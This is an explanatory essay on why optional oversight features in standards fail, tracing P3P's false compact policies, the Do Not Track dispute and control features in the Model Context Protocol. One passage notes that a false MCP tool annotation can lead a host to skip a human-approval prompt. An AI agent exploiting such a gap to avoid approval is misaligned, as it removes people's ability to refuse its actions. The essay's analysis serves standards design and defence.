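# Why oversight features in interoperability standards get ignored or stripped

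## How control features are written into technical standards

An interoperability standard is a public description of how products from different makers must behave to work together. A browser from one company can open a page on a server that runs another company's software because both follow the same standards for addresses, messages and page formats. An implementer is anyone who builds software to a standard and decides which parts of it to include.

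Many standards also contain oversight features, which let a user, an operator or an authority limit, approve, trace or refuse what a system does. Examples include privacy declarations, opt-out signals, provenance labels, public logs and approval prompts. These features are often optional controls, meaning an implementer can leave them out and the product will still exchange data with everything else. Optional controls have a poor record on the internet, though a few have worked well. The issue is pressing again because the new protocols for AI agents contain similar features.

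### Voluntary adoption

Nobody has to adopt an internet standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols, does not try to mandate or police the use of its standards (Alvestrand, 2004). *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as a description of how to do something if you want to do it. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision of the IETF's rules, likewise describes the internet as resting on "voluntary adherence" to open protocols.

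Any pressure to follow a standard comes from the parties an implementer needs to reach. In *There Are No Standards Police*, Nottingham (2024) gives the example of a website owner, who needs the site to work in browsers and so has to follow the documents in which browser makers describe what their products do. No one can penalise the owner for breaking a rule, but a site that browsers cannot display is useless. Most specifications never come with this kind of pressure. For every success like HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, Nottingham counts hundreds that did not catch on.

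Nottingham regards voluntary adoption as a strength, since a bad specification can fail in the market without doing much damage. Competitors can also cooperate in a standards body without risking competition enforcement partly because adoption is voluntary. But the need to interoperate pushes implementers towards the features that their counterparts depend on, and the exchange can by definition work without an optional control. Any pressure to include one has to come from elsewhere, such as customers, the law or a company that controls access to users.

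### How the W3C and the IETF decide

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is a membership organisation that publishes web standards called Recommendations. Its process rules define consensus as support from a substantial number of people with no sustained objection from anyone (W3C, 2023). If a working group cannot reach consensus, its chair can still record a decision over dissent once the group has duly considered the objections. A vote, with at most one ballot per organisation, is a last resort for breaking a deadlock. Anyone, member or not, can then file a Formal Objection. W3C staff try to mediate, and if they fail, they must start forming a Council within 90 days of the objection to uphold or overrule it. The Council is drawn from the consortium's Advisory Board and its Technical Architecture Group. Objectors must make their own case, and W3C warns in its guide to the procedure that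 people who argue only that something "is bad for privacy" should not expect the Council to do their research. A draft that the group considers complete becomes a Candidate Recommendation. The group then gathers evidence that independent products can implement each feature, and the member organisations' representatives review the draft. Until August 2025, they reviewed it at a separate, later stage, which no longer exists (Daoust, 2025, *Process 2025*). W3C (2025) said the change reduced administrative steps and kept the qualifications for a Recommendation the same.

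The IETF has no members and does not decide by vote. Anyone can join a working group's discussion, and the group's chair judges whether it has reached "rough consensus". According to *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), a draft that describes existing practice, a proposal needs substantial support among those who engaged with it, and the group has to address every objection. This means hearing the objection, understanding it and dealing with it on its merits, but the group need not change the proposal to accommodate it. The number of people behind an objection does not settle the matter. A finished document goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, the IETF's approval board, which invites comments from anyone for at least two weeks before it decides. Approved documents are published as numbered Requests for Comments (RFCs). A participant who thinks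 the working group got it wrong can appeal to its chair, then to the responsible area director, then to the steering group and finally to the Internet Architecture Board.

In both bodies, implementers have more influence than the formal rules on consensus suggest. Nottingham and Resnick allow a chair to treat implementers' interest or lack of interest in a proposal as evidence about whether anyone will deploy it. The IETF's draft process rules require more for promotion to full Internet Standard. A specification needs at least two independent, interoperating implementations in wide use, and no unused features that greatly complicate implementation. Such tests catch designs that look fine on paper but fail in practice. But a company that doesn't want a control in its product can weaken the case for that control simply by not building it. In *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards*, Nottingham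 (2026) recalls an engineer from a very large technology company publicly declaring that its product would not implement a specification, clearly implying that the working group should not bother to adopt it. Nottingham adds that engineers often have very good reasons to refuse. Outsiders may find it hard to tell a technical refusal from a commercial one.

A standards group may make a feature optional in order to reach agreement. *Consensus in Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2024) describes how network operators disagreed with implementers and privacy advocates over how much information QUIC, a newer internet transport protocol, should make available to networks. They settled on a small signal called the spin bit and made it optional to implement, though neither side was enthusiastic. The compromise allowed the group to finish the standard, but it left each implementer to decide whether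 to include the signal.

### Requirement levels

Specifications use a few capitalised words to show how binding a rule is. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defined these words, and other organisations have adopted them. For example, a rule for calendar software might read, "A calendar program MUST ask its owner before it shares an appointment."

The word MUST makes asking an absolute requirement, so a program that shares an appointment without asking does not conform to the standard, whatever its maker's reasons.

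With SHOULD, the maker can leave the question out for a valid reason in particular circumstances, after understanding and weighing the full implications. A company calendar might qualify if its owner had already agreed to share everything with colleagues. The maker alone judges whether the reason is good enough, and Bradner's definition does not require the maker to record the reason or tell anyone. An outsider who finds that a program never asks therefore cannot tell whether the maker weighed the decision or simply neglected it.

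A feature marked MAY is truly optional. One maker can include it because customers want it and another can omit it, and neither has to justify the choice. Bradner still says that programs with the option and programs without it MUST be prepared to interoperate, except for whatever the option provides. This guarantee makes an optional feature safe to add to a standard, but it also lets a maker leave the feature out without its product being cut off from others.

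*Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) clarified that the key words carry their special meanings only in capitals, so a lower-case "must" is ordinary English. It also noted that much binding text uses none of these words. If the calendar rule read "the program asks its owner before it shares an appointment", it could still be a requirement, but the reader would have to work that out from the context.

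Bradner told authors to use words such as MUST sparingly, and only where interoperation requires them or to limit behaviour that could cause harm. The example of harm is a program that keeps retransmitting data, which can congest a network. The calendar rule does not fit these criteria easily. Interoperation does not require it, because the appointment arrives whether or not the program asks the user. Its supporters would have to argue that the rule prevents harm and persuade the working group that a loss of privacy counts. They might succeed, but a rule about the user's control over data exchange needs this extra argument, while a rule about the exchange itself gets a MUST almost automatically.

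### Rules that no counterpart can observe

Even if the supporters win and the calendar rule keeps its MUST, the receiving calendar cannot detect a breach. It gets an identical appointment whether or not the sending program asked its owner, so it cannot refuse the appointment for breaking the rule.

Protocols for AI agents contain current examples of control features. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, usually by operating other software. An agent protocol is a shared format through which agents communicate with tools, services, users or other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used standard for connecting AI applications to tools, which are operations such as querying a database. In MCP, the host is the application that runs the model, and a server is a program that offers it tools. The host requests a list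 of tools from the server, the model picks one, the host sends the call, and the server returns the result. MCP documents call the part of the host that handles this traffic the "client".

The *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol specification, in the version of 28 July 2026, contains MUSTs that differ greatly in practical force. Every request MUST carry certain metadata, including the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server can detect immediately if these fields are missing. A server can also label a tool's parameter so that the client copies its value into an HTTP header. If the label doesn't follow a strict syntax, clients that connect over HTTP MUST drop the tool from the list, so a developer who breaks this rule will find the tool missing.

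The same page specifies that clients MUST treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. These annotations are optional labels describing how a tool behaves, such as whether it only reads data or can destroy it. But trust is applied inside the host, and a host that trusts every label can send exactly the same calls as one that trusts none, so the server cannot tell them apart.

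When the other side of a connection can't tell whether a rule has been followed, a MUST may bind no more than a SHOULD. Under either word, an implementer inclined to skip the rule faces no refused connection, error message or complaint from the other side. The difference does matter to implementers who want to conform, because MUST removes the room for exceptions that SHOULD leaves. It can also matter to an auditor, large customer or court able to look inside the product, since an absolute rule is easier to test against. Nottingham allows that "perhaps we do sometimes have standards police" where regulators accept conformity to a standard as evidence that a company has met a legal duty.

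### Four kinds of control

Optional controls differ in who has to act before they have any effect.

| Kind of control | Example | What has to happen for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| A declaration about oneself | A website's machine-readable privacy policy | The declaration is true, and someone reads it and acts on it |
| A preference sent to another party | A browser's signal that its user does not want to be tracked | The recipient changes its behaviour |
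| A record or identity that others can check | A public log of the certificates that identify websites | Someone checks, and refuses or reports what does not match |
| A step that waits for human approval | A prompt before an agent deletes a file | The software waits, and the person can refuse |

A declaration is easy to see but hard to verify, because the party that writes it has the most to gain if it is false. The sender of a preference usually learns little about what the recipient did with it. There was never an agreed duty to respond to Do Not Track, the browser signal in the table. A third party can test checkable records without relying on anyone's good faith, but a missing record means little unless everything of that kind is supposed to have one. Approval steps leave the least evidence, because they take place between one product and one person, and others on the network see only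 the action that follows.

Designers can combine control features. For example, an MCP tool annotation is a declaration by the server, and a host may use it to decide which calls need a person's approval. A false annotation can then cause the host to skip an approval prompt it would otherwise have shown.

### Four ways to fail

A standard can include a control that no product implements. Nottingham lists published standards that are never implemented among the quieter forms of refusal. Here the cause lies with implementers, who may find the feature costly, badly designed or contrary to their interests.

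Other controls are built into products but change nothing. An operator honours a control by changing its behaviour as the control requires, but software can receive an opt-out signal, and even display or log it, while the operator carries on as before. A survey that counts how many products support a feature will record this as a success, because feature lists show support but not whether operators honour the control.

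A control can fail even when the sender includes it and the recipient would have honoured it, because an intermediary may strip it, meaning remove the feature or its data. The intermediary may be a middlebox, which is a device or service between two endpoints that inspects, changes or blocks traffic, or a platform that discards the labels attached to a photograph when a user uploads it.

Finally, the working group can withdraw the control from the standard. Under the W3C's 2023 rules, a group could mark a feature of a Candidate Recommendation as "at risk" and later drop it without publishing a new Candidate Recommendation. The IETF's test for unused features can also lead to the removal of a complicated control when a specification comes up for promotion. Controls are often withdrawn because no one built them, which leaves no implementation evidence for keeping them.

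The cause of the failure limits what a standards body can do about it. Changing SHOULD to MUST might persuade an undecided implementer, but it does not affect a middlebox whose owner never intended to follow the standard.

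## P3P: privacy declarations without verification

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was a W3C standard that let websites declare, in a form software could read, how they handled personal data. A browser could compare the declaration with its user's preferences and act on the result, so the user wouldn't have to read every site's privacy policy. Sites wrote their own declarations, and almost nobody checked them. Once Microsoft's Internet Explorer began blocking certain cookies that arrived without a declaration, thousands of sites sent declarations that were wrong, copied or meaningless.

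W3C (2002) published P3P 1.0 as a Recommendation on 16 April 2002, after five years of work by a group that included privacy advocates, data protection commissioners and e-commerce companies. Lorrie Cranor, one of P3P's designers, recalled in Carnegie Mellon University's *Comments on Federal Trade Commission Preliminary Staff Report* (2011) that browsers were originally meant to negotiate with websites over privacy on their users' behalf. The group dropped negotiation before the release, leaving a format for one-sided statements by websites.

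### Full policies and compact policies

A full P3P policy is a file in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data. It names the organisation responsible for the site and states what data the site collects, why, who receives it and how long they keep it. It also states whether people can see their own records and how they can complain. Sites choose most of their answers from fixed lists, including 12 purposes, from running the website to telephone marketing, and 17 categories of data.

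A browser that supports P3P first looks for a reference file, usually at a standard address on the site, that lists which policy covers which pages. It then fetches the policy and compares it with the user's settings. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.0 (P3P1.0) Specification* (Cranor, Langheinrich and colleagues, 2000), a late draft, gives the example of a shopper who has asked for a warning whenever a site wants her telephone number. Her browser stays silent while she looks through the catalogue and warns her at the checkout.

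Fetching these files takes time, and a browser has to decide quickly what to do with a cookie, which is data that a website stores in the browser and receives back on later visits. P3P therefore also defined the compact policy, a line of short codes called tokens that a server sends in an HTTP header along with the cookie. The summary loses information. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a company that keeps browsing data indefinitely for administration and research. The company also uses visitors' first names to tailor decisions to them, unless they opt out, and keeps the names only as long as it needs to. The standard compact policy lists both retention periods without showing which one applies to the names.

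Compact policies were optional, but a site that used one also had to publish a full policy and make its compact statements "in good faith". A browser can check that the full policy exists, but not whether the statements were made in good faith. The 2000 draft included no technical means of making sites follow their policies, and left enforcement to laws and self-regulatory programmes.

### How Internet Explorer used compact policies

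Internet Explorer 6, one of the first browsers to support P3P, evaluated cookies only by their compact policies, although the full policy was authoritative. It was strictest with third-party cookies, which come from a site other than the one the user is visiting, such as an advertising network with a banner on a news page. The network gets the same cookie back from every page that carries its banners, so it can follow a person across unrelated sites.

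*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) describes the default cookie filter in Internet Explorer 7 and 8. The browser rejected third-party cookies that came with no compact policy or with an "unsatisfactory" one, roughly one stating that the site used personally identifiable information without letting the user opt in or out. It accepted the rest.

Suppose an advertising network sends a cookie with the compact policy `NOI DEVa TAIa OUR BUS UNI STA`, a real string that Leon and colleagues found 359 times. Its seven tokens have these meanings:

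| Token | What the site declares |
|---|---|
| NOI | It keeps no information identified with the user |
| DEVa | It always uses the data for research and development |
| TAIa | It always uses the data to customise the current visit |
| OUR | Only the site and companies acting for it receive the data |
| BUS | The full policy explains how long it keeps the data |
| UNI | It collects login names or similar identifiers |
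| STA | It uses cookies or similar mechanisms |

The policy is valid because it contains at least one token from each of the five groups that P3P required: access, purpose, recipient, retention and category. Internet Explorer checks the policy against its list of unsatisfactory token combinations, finds no match and accepts the cookie.

The network could instead send `AMZN`, which was Amazon's entire compact policy in 2010. P3P does not define this token. Internet Explorer ignored tokens it did not recognise and did not check whether the required groups were present, so it would have found nothing that matched the list and would have accepted this cookie too.

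Two rules in P3P made a string of nonsense equivalent to a promise to collect and use no data. First, software had to treat an unrecognised token as if it were absent, a common way to let a vocabulary grow without breaking older programs. Second, anything a site left out counted as a denial, because sites declared what they did with data and not what they refrained from doing. `AMZN` still broke the rule about the five groups, but that rule had no effect unless somebody enforced it. In December 2000, the working group's list of unfinished tasks included deciding what a browser should do with an invalid policy.

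Internet Explorer's filter blocked third-party cookies from sites that sent no compact policy and from sites that admitted to profiling identifiable people without giving them a choice. Almost any other string kept the cookies working. Leon and colleagues found no errors in 21,963 compact policies, of which Internet Explorer would have classed only 118 as unsatisfactory. They found errors in another 11,176, of which it would have classed 263 as unsatisfactory, so about 98% of the faulty policies left their cookies unblocked.

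### How many sites adopted P3P

Adoption was moderate and uneven. For *P3P Deployment on Websites* (2007), Cranor, Egelman and colleagues checked 5,856 sites in 2006 that an earlier study had examined in 2003. Among the sites they could reach, the share with a full P3P policy had risen from 10.25% to 13.59%. They also ran 19,999 typical search terms through three search engines and found P3P policies at about 10% of the top 20 results. For shopping searches, the figure was 21%.

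US federal government sites accounted for about two thirds of the net growth in P3P use on the list between 2003 and 2006, based on the study's percentages. Adoption on those sites rose from 2% to 32%, which the researchers attributed to a 2002 law that required agencies to post machine-readable privacy policies. Adoption fell slightly among the shopping sites on the list, and from 31% to 25% in a group of especially popular sites.

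Only 27% of the P3P policies that researchers tested in 2006 were free of syntax errors. Most errors were minor, such as a reference to an outdated version of P3P, but about 9% of policies had errors serious enough to stop software from evaluating them. Yahoo also automatically attached its own P3P policy to its hosting customers' websites, even though those customers' practices could be very different from Yahoo's.

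According to Carnegie Mellon University, Microsoft's cookie filter led to widespread adoption of compact policies among advertising networks and other companies that depended on third-party cookies. Many of these companies posted only the compact policy, the part that the filter examined.

### Errors in 33,139 compact policies

To test compact policies, Leon and colleagues assembled 55,636 web addresses, mostly from a search engine's store of sites known to have them. They also included sites with privacy seals from the certification company TRUSTe, the 100 most-visited sites and 75 advertising networks. In August 2010 their crawler retrieved compact policies from 33,139 of these addresses. Their software checked the policies for undefined tokens, missing tokens and contradictions, such as a site declaring that it used data for telephone marketing but did not collect contact details.

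It found errors in 11,176 policies, or 34%. The most common error was missing tokens, which affected 6,402 policies, and 3,839 contained undefined tokens. The researchers did not count one common, harmless error, an unnecessary letter in the token `CURa`. Six domains that hosted many sites produced nearly 40% of the faulty policies, so there were fewer separate decisions than faulty policies. When the researchers counted repeated policies on a domain only once, the error rate fell to 24%.

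Many of the strings came from Microsoft's own support site, which recommended `CAO PSA OUR` to developers whose pages lost cookies inside frames (windows within a page that show content from another address). This policy is invalid because it doesn't declare what data the site collects or how long the site keeps it. Leon and colleagues found it 2,756 times, about a quarter of all the faulty policies. Only 31 of those sites had the full policy that P3P required. Microsoft removed the advice shortly after the study appeared.

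A blog post on the publisher O'Reilly's website recommended a longer string for getting cookies past any privacy setting. That string contains no detectable error, so the researchers counted its 4,360 copies as correct. When they examined 30 of the sites that used it, they found human-readable privacy policies on only half, and none of those policies properly matched the string. The true rate of misstatement was therefore probably well above 34%. The faulty policies and the copies of this string together make up 47% of the sample, although a few of the copies may have been accurate by chance.

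Certification made no visible difference to the error rate. Of the 391 TRUSTe-certified sites with compact policies, 134 had errors, again 34%. TRUSTe later acknowledged that its routine reviews did not cover P3P.

### The placeholder policies of Facebook and Google

Among the 100 most-visited sites, 48 had compact policies, and 21 of those contained errors. In 2009, Facebook's policy was one made-up token, `HONK`. By 2010, Facebook had replaced it with `DSP LAW`, two real tokens that concern dispute resolution and give no information about data. After the study came out, the company switched to English text: "Facebook does not have a P3P policy. Learn why here", followed by a link. The linked page explained that the W3C had suspended work on P3P, that most modern browsers did not fully support it and that the standard no longer reflected current technology.

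Google's header took the same form, with the words "This is not a P3P policy!" and a link. A person would read this as a refusal to take part. Internet Explorer treated the words as undefined tokens, discarded them all and accepted the cookie as though Google had promised not to track anyone.

In February 2012, days after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was tracking users of Apple's Safari browser without their knowledge, Microsoft publicly accused Google of circumventing Internet Explorer's privacy settings too. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Accuses Google of Bypassing IE Privacy Settings* attributed the charge to Dean Hachamovitch, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the browser. Google's head of communications, Whetstone, replied in *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting* that P3P was a "self-declaration" protocol from 2002, and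 that it was well known, including to Microsoft, that sites could not practically comply with it and still offer modern web features.

Google's and Facebook's reasons explain why a company might not write an accurate P3P policy, but not why it would send a placeholder instead of no header at all. If it had sent no header, Internet Explorer would have blocked its cookies on other companies' pages, where features such as Facebook's "Like" button depended on them.

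Microsoft's position was also weak. Leon and colleagues had published the flaw 17 months earlier and found faulty policies on Microsoft's own msn.com and live.com. Internet Explorer still accepted undefined tokens by default.

The scale of the practice was also easy to overstate. The study had found errors in a third of the *compact policies* it collected, including typing mistakes as well as deliberate placeholders, but a message from Barnes (2012) to a W3C mailing list put the practice at around a third of websites.

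### What a stricter browser could have caught

Microsoft eventually added an option to Internet Explorer 10 and 11 that rejected any compact policy containing an undefined token (Microsoft, *Strict P3P Validation*, 2013). Users had to find the option in the advanced settings and turn it on.

The option would have stopped `AMZN` and Google's sentence. But `DSP LAW` and `CAO PSA OUR` consist entirely of defined tokens, so a test for undefined ones would have let them through. In the 2010 sample, only about a third of the faulty policies contained undefined tokens. The harmless `CURa` slip was the only fault in another 5,295 policies, and if the option treated it as undefined, it would have penalised more careless sites than suspicious ones. Microsoft may have left the option off to avoid this kind of breakage, since users tend to blame the browser when a site stops working.

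The P3P working group had proposed a more thorough test in its 2006 P3P 1.1 specification. Browsers MUST NOT rely on compact policies that broke the rules or were obviously wrong, and compact policies without a full policy were invalid. The second condition alone would have disqualified 79% of the sites in the 2010 sample. But Cranor and colleagues published P3P 1.1 only as a Working Group Note, because too few implementers supported it for the group to continue, and the companies that would have had to build the stricter check were under no pressure to finish the specification.

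Even that test would have checked only form, so a site could still have published a full policy that was well-formed, consistent and false. MCP's tool annotations are also unverified declarations.

### Complexity, browser support and enforcement

Companies often blamed P3P's complexity. After Amazon replaced `AMZN` with a compact policy that looked valid, it said in its full policy file that the format's "binary limitations" prevented it from describing its practices adequately. Some errors do look like honest confusion, such as writing `OPT` for `OTP` or using a token from an early draft. Roughly a third of the sites whose tokens contradicted each other on subjects such as telemarketing had a full policy, which suggests that sites in this group were trying to comply. But only 7% of the far more numerous sites with missing or undefined tokens had one. Complexity cannot explain `HONK`, and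 administrators who copied a string from a blog did not need to understand the vocabulary.

Cranor, who helped design the P3P vocabulary and so had an interest in defending it, told the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that the largest barrier to P3P adoption was a lack of incentives. The evidence mostly supports this, although Internet Explorer did create an effective incentive. It rewarded sites for sending a P3P header, whether or not the header was accurate.

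Facebook's complaint about browser support was accurate. Netscape 7 also supported P3P, but Firefox, Safari and Chrome never did. Some developers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began writing the code but apparently abandoned it. The limited support helps explain why the standard stagnated, since a company that described its practices carefully would reach only some of its visitors, but it does not explain the false declarations. Internet Explorer was popular enough on its own to be a gatekeeper, a party that others must satisfy to reach users, and the advertising networks responded to it. More browsers with the same filter would probably have attracted more meaningless strings.

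The failure to enforce better explains why the false declarations persisted. In 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding, as a representation on which consumers "can be expected to rely". Leon and colleagues reported in 2010 that the FTC had never acted against a deceptive machine-readable policy, though it appeared to have the authority. Cranor urged it to act the following year. Out-Law's *ICO 'enquires' about Google's system for serving third-party cookies* reported that the UK's privacy regulator asked Google for an explanation after Microsoft's complaint.

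Nobody knows how well enforcement would have worked. A regulator could have compared a company's practices with its declaration, which no browser can do. A case over a string like Facebook's `DSP LAW` would have been fairly direct, because that string implied that Facebook collected no data through its cookies. Google's sentence would have been harder to call deceptive, since it was true in English and misleading only when software processed it.

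The federal websites offer some indirect evidence that legal duties help. Cranor and colleagues cited a 2005 study that found syntax errors in 13% of the P3P policies on a list of US government sites, compared with 69% on a list of sites with a commercial privacy seal. The law that probably led federal agencies to adopt P3P may also have encouraged them to write their policies carefully. But government sites also collect and share less data, so their policies may have been easier to write.

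### The end of P3P

The W3C closed the P3P working group in 2006 for lack of industry participation, but companies could not drop their compact policies while Internet Explorer still used them to filter cookies. By October 2013, Internet Explorer was the only mainstream browser that supported P3P, and Microsoft removed the feature from its browsers with Windows 10. On 30 August 2018, the W3C retired the P3P 1.1 document with a notice that nobody should implement it as it stood.

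## Do Not Track: a signal without an agreed duty to respond

Do Not Track (DNT) was a browser setting that sent websites a request not to track the user. P3P had relied on sites to describe their own practices, while DNT relied on them to act on the user's request. Firefox, Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome all offered the setting by the end of 2012. But the companies that received the signal never agreed on what it required of them, and most ignored it.

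### The header and the two documents

Whenever a browser requests a page, an image or a script, it sends several lines of text, called headers, with the request. For a user who had turned DNT on, the browser added one more:

`DNT: 1`

A 0 meant that the user accepted tracking, and a browser was supposed to leave the line out if the user had made no choice. The researcher Sid Stamm wrote the first prototype in only a few minutes in 2009, according to *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track* (Hoyt, 2020).

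The W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group, which first met in September 2011, split the work into two documents. *Tracking Preference Expression* defined the header and the replies a site could send. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* was meant to define what a recipient had to do.

Suppose a person with DNT on opens a newspaper's website, and the page carries a banner from an advertising network. The browser sends `DNT: 1` to both companies. The final version of *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) let the network publish a small file at a standard address with a one-letter code for its practice, such as N for no tracking or D for disregarding the preference. The browser could read this file but, as with a P3P policy, could not verify it. The document set requirements for how a recipient should communicate its compliance, but not for how it should comply.

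The final version of *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) set out the duties of those who received the signal. When a user visited a newspaper's site that carried a network's advertisements, the newspaper was the first party, meaning the site the user intended to visit. It could still collect data about the visit and use it to choose its own content and advertisements, but it could not share the data with companies that were themselves barred from collecting it. The network was a third party. Unless an exception applied, it could not collect data that would link the visit to the user's activity elsewhere, or place a unique identifier in a cookie. The exceptions covered users who had consented, data that could no longer identify anyone, and four purposes: limiting how often someone sees the same advertisement, billing and auditing, security, and fixing errors.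 The network could also show an advertisement chosen to suit the page.

Most of these rules used MUST or MUST NOT, and a company that disregarded the signal had to say so and explain why in its privacy policy. But the rules applied only to companies that chose to claim they followed them, so a network that made no such claim could ignore the signal without breaching the document.

The header was easy to standardise because it took browser makers almost no work to add and did not by itself change anyone's business. The compliance document was harder because each of its rules determined which companies would lose data. The group had substantially completed the document defining the header in 2013, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). The compliance document became a Candidate Recommendation only in April 2016, after most of the advertising industry's representatives had left.

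### Early support and an ambiguous promise

In 2007, before the header existed, ten US consumer groups called for a national Do Not Track list modelled on the Do Not Call list for telemarketing. That list never appeared, but in 2009 FTC staff recommended that companies give people a choice about data collection for targeted advertising. Hoyt dates browser support for the header to January 2011 in Firefox, March in Internet Explorer 9 and April in Safari. Google added it to Chrome in November 2012.

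The advertising industry at first appeared willing to cooperate. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of US advertising trade associations, ran a programme that let people opt out of advertisements based on their browsing. In February 2012, at an event held by the White House and the FTC, the DAA announced that it would start adding browser signals to this programme and expected to finish within nine months. The next month, the FTC reported that the DAA had committed to honouring the browser tools.

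The DAA's programme stopped targeted advertisements but not the tracking behind them, an approach that participants called "Do Not Target". The FTC wanted a signal that would also stop most data collection, or "Do Not Collect". The promise was also easy to make at the time, because few people opted out. Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, put the number of people using the DAA's opt-out at fewer than 2 million in April 2013, in a country of more than 300 million.

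### Internet Explorer 10 and the Apache patch

In May 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send DNT by default. The working group reached a consensus against default signals the following month, but Microsoft went ahead. Microsoft argued that privacy should be built into a product from the start and that people should have more control over data about their behaviour. Users could turn the signal off when they set up Windows 8.

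Roy Fielding of Adobe, an editor of the *Preference Expression* document and a leading developer of the Apache web server, argued against the default. He said that DNT protects nobody unless recipients believe that a real person chose it, according to The Register's *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting* (2012). Sites would ignore a signal that Microsoft had chosen for everyone, leaving Internet Explorer users who did object to tracking with no way to say so. Mozilla also opposed the default. The final specification contains the same argument and adds that a default signal would put eight useless bytes in every request.

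Fielding was probably right about how recipients would react. His argument is less convincing as a principle, because sending no signal was also a default, one that favoured the companies that tracked people. The rule was also fairly new. The Register noted that the group added its text on user choice after Microsoft released a preview of Windows 8 in February 2012, and MediaPost's *Can Apache's Do-Not-Track Killer Survive?* reported that many observers thought Internet Explorer 10 complied with the W3C's draft.

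Fielding then changed the default configuration of the Apache server. The new lines deleted the DNT header from any request sent by Internet Explorer 10 before the website's own software could read it. The server could not distinguish a default setting from a user's deliberate choice, so it deleted the header in both cases. The final specification prohibits software outside the user's control from deleting a tracking preference, although Fielding could argue that a browser's default setting does not express the user's preference.

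The Register predicted that millions of servers would ignore Internet Explorer 10's signal, since about 60% of websites used Apache. That was probably an overestimate. The lines that made Apache ignore the signal were in the configuration file supplied with version 2.4.3, which site owners could edit, and Apache's developers disabled them in the next release, according to its change log. The longer-lasting damage was to the signal's credibility, because a company that received DNT could now say it did not know who had turned it on. Microsoft kept the signal on by default until April 2015.

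Advertisers also worried about antivirus programs, browser extensions and Wi-Fi routers that could add the header. At a meeting in Sunnyvale, California, in May 2013, the group discussed ways to ensure that only users could set it, but many participants doubted that any would work. In July, Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association in the DAA, said members were receiving DNT from 20–25% of their users and expected the figure to approach 50% soon. Shane Wiley of Yahoo cited predictions of more than 80%. Zaneis said the industry had once been prepared to treat the signal as an opt-out, but that this was "no longer tenable".

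Alex Fowler of Mozilla asked for published evidence of this growth, and the group's chairs concluded that the extent of the problem was unclear. The predictions were probably too high. A November 2018 survey by the search company DuckDuckGo found that about 23% of US adults had DNT enabled. However, a survey of people is not directly comparable with a count of web traffic, and Microsoft had stopped enabling DNT by default by then.

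### What counted as tracking

A server needs a browser's internet address to send it a page, so some data had to keep flowing whatever DNT meant. The group disagreed over what third parties could keep afterwards. In June 2013, it had two competing texts: the June Draft, which one of its chairs prepared with W3C staff, and an alternative from the DAA and other companies. The chairs kept calling the alternative the "DAA Proposal", although the DAA objected that many groups supported it.

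| Text | What counted as tracking |
|---|---|
| June Draft, 2013 | Keeping or using data after a request is complete, if the data can be linked to a particular user, browser or device |
| DAA Proposal, 2013 | Collecting and keeping, or using, the addresses of pages or sites visited across unaffiliated websites, linked to a particular user or device |
| Final documents, 2019 | Collecting data about a user's activity across different contexts, and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context where the activity took place |

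The difference between the 2013 texts would have decided whether DNT did anything. If someone with DNT on read about off-road vehicles on several sites carrying the same network's advertisements, the June Draft would have barred the network from keeping a record of those visits linked to the reader's cookie, except for the permitted purposes. The DAA Proposal would have let the network use the page addresses to calculate an interest score and then delete the addresses. Wiley gave the example of a cookie numbered 1234, with a score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers. Once the addresses were deleted, the profile would no longer have counted as tracking, and the network could have continued to target the reader with car advertisements.

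Advertising companies argued that this "aggregate scoring" was a real reduction in what they stored, since a list of interests reveals less than a browsing history. They also said they needed detailed records for security, for proving that advertisements had run and, for up to seven years, for accounting. David Wainberg of the advertising company AppNexus argued that the June Draft was too broad and would harm the diversity of publishers on the internet. Alan Chapell, another participant, warned that rules aimed at third parties would favour large first parties. This objection had some merit, since even the final rules let a company with a popular site use what it learned from visitors there.

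Privacy advocates replied that the sensitive information was what a person read, not the web address. Brookman pointed out that a company could delete an address and keep a precise description of the page. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wanted DNT to stop third parties from assigning any unique identifiers. It argued that companies can change their retention policies and that governments can obtain stored data through legal process. EFF and others considered some limit on identifiers a condition of any agreement.

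In June 2012, participants from EFF, Mozilla and Stanford University proposed a compromise, a cookie that would place each user in a group of at least 1,024 people with similar interests without identifying anyone individually. Advertisers were open to targeting groups but wanted to keep using unique identifiers to assign people to them. The two sides discussed the idea at length in 2013 but did not agree.

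### The chairs' decision in July 2013

The group's co-chairs had to choose between the texts. They were Matthias Schunter of Intel and Peter Swire, a professor who had joined in November 2012 to lead the compliance work. Swire had earlier suggested that a successful standard should significantly change existing practice and be widely adopted by companies. The group recognised at the time that these aims might conflict.

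The chairs received 27 formal comments and hundreds of emails. They chose the June Draft on 15 July 2013 and explained why the next day in W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision on "What Base Text to Use"* (2013). Their main reason was that, under the DAA Proposal, DNT would change neither targeting nor collection. They also doubted that the public would understand the DAA's definition, since the group itself had needed two conference calls and many rounds of email to understand it. They welcomed some of the DAA's measures for removing identifying details from stored data, but said these did not address the tracking in Do Not Track.

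Aleecia McDonald, Swire's predecessor as co-chair, made the more damaging criticism that the proposal restricted companies less than the DAA's existing opt-out programme did. Zaneis called it "more of a data hygiene practice" and did not present it as an opt-out. The industry had therefore gone from offering to treat DNT as an opt-out to offering less than its opt-out already provided.

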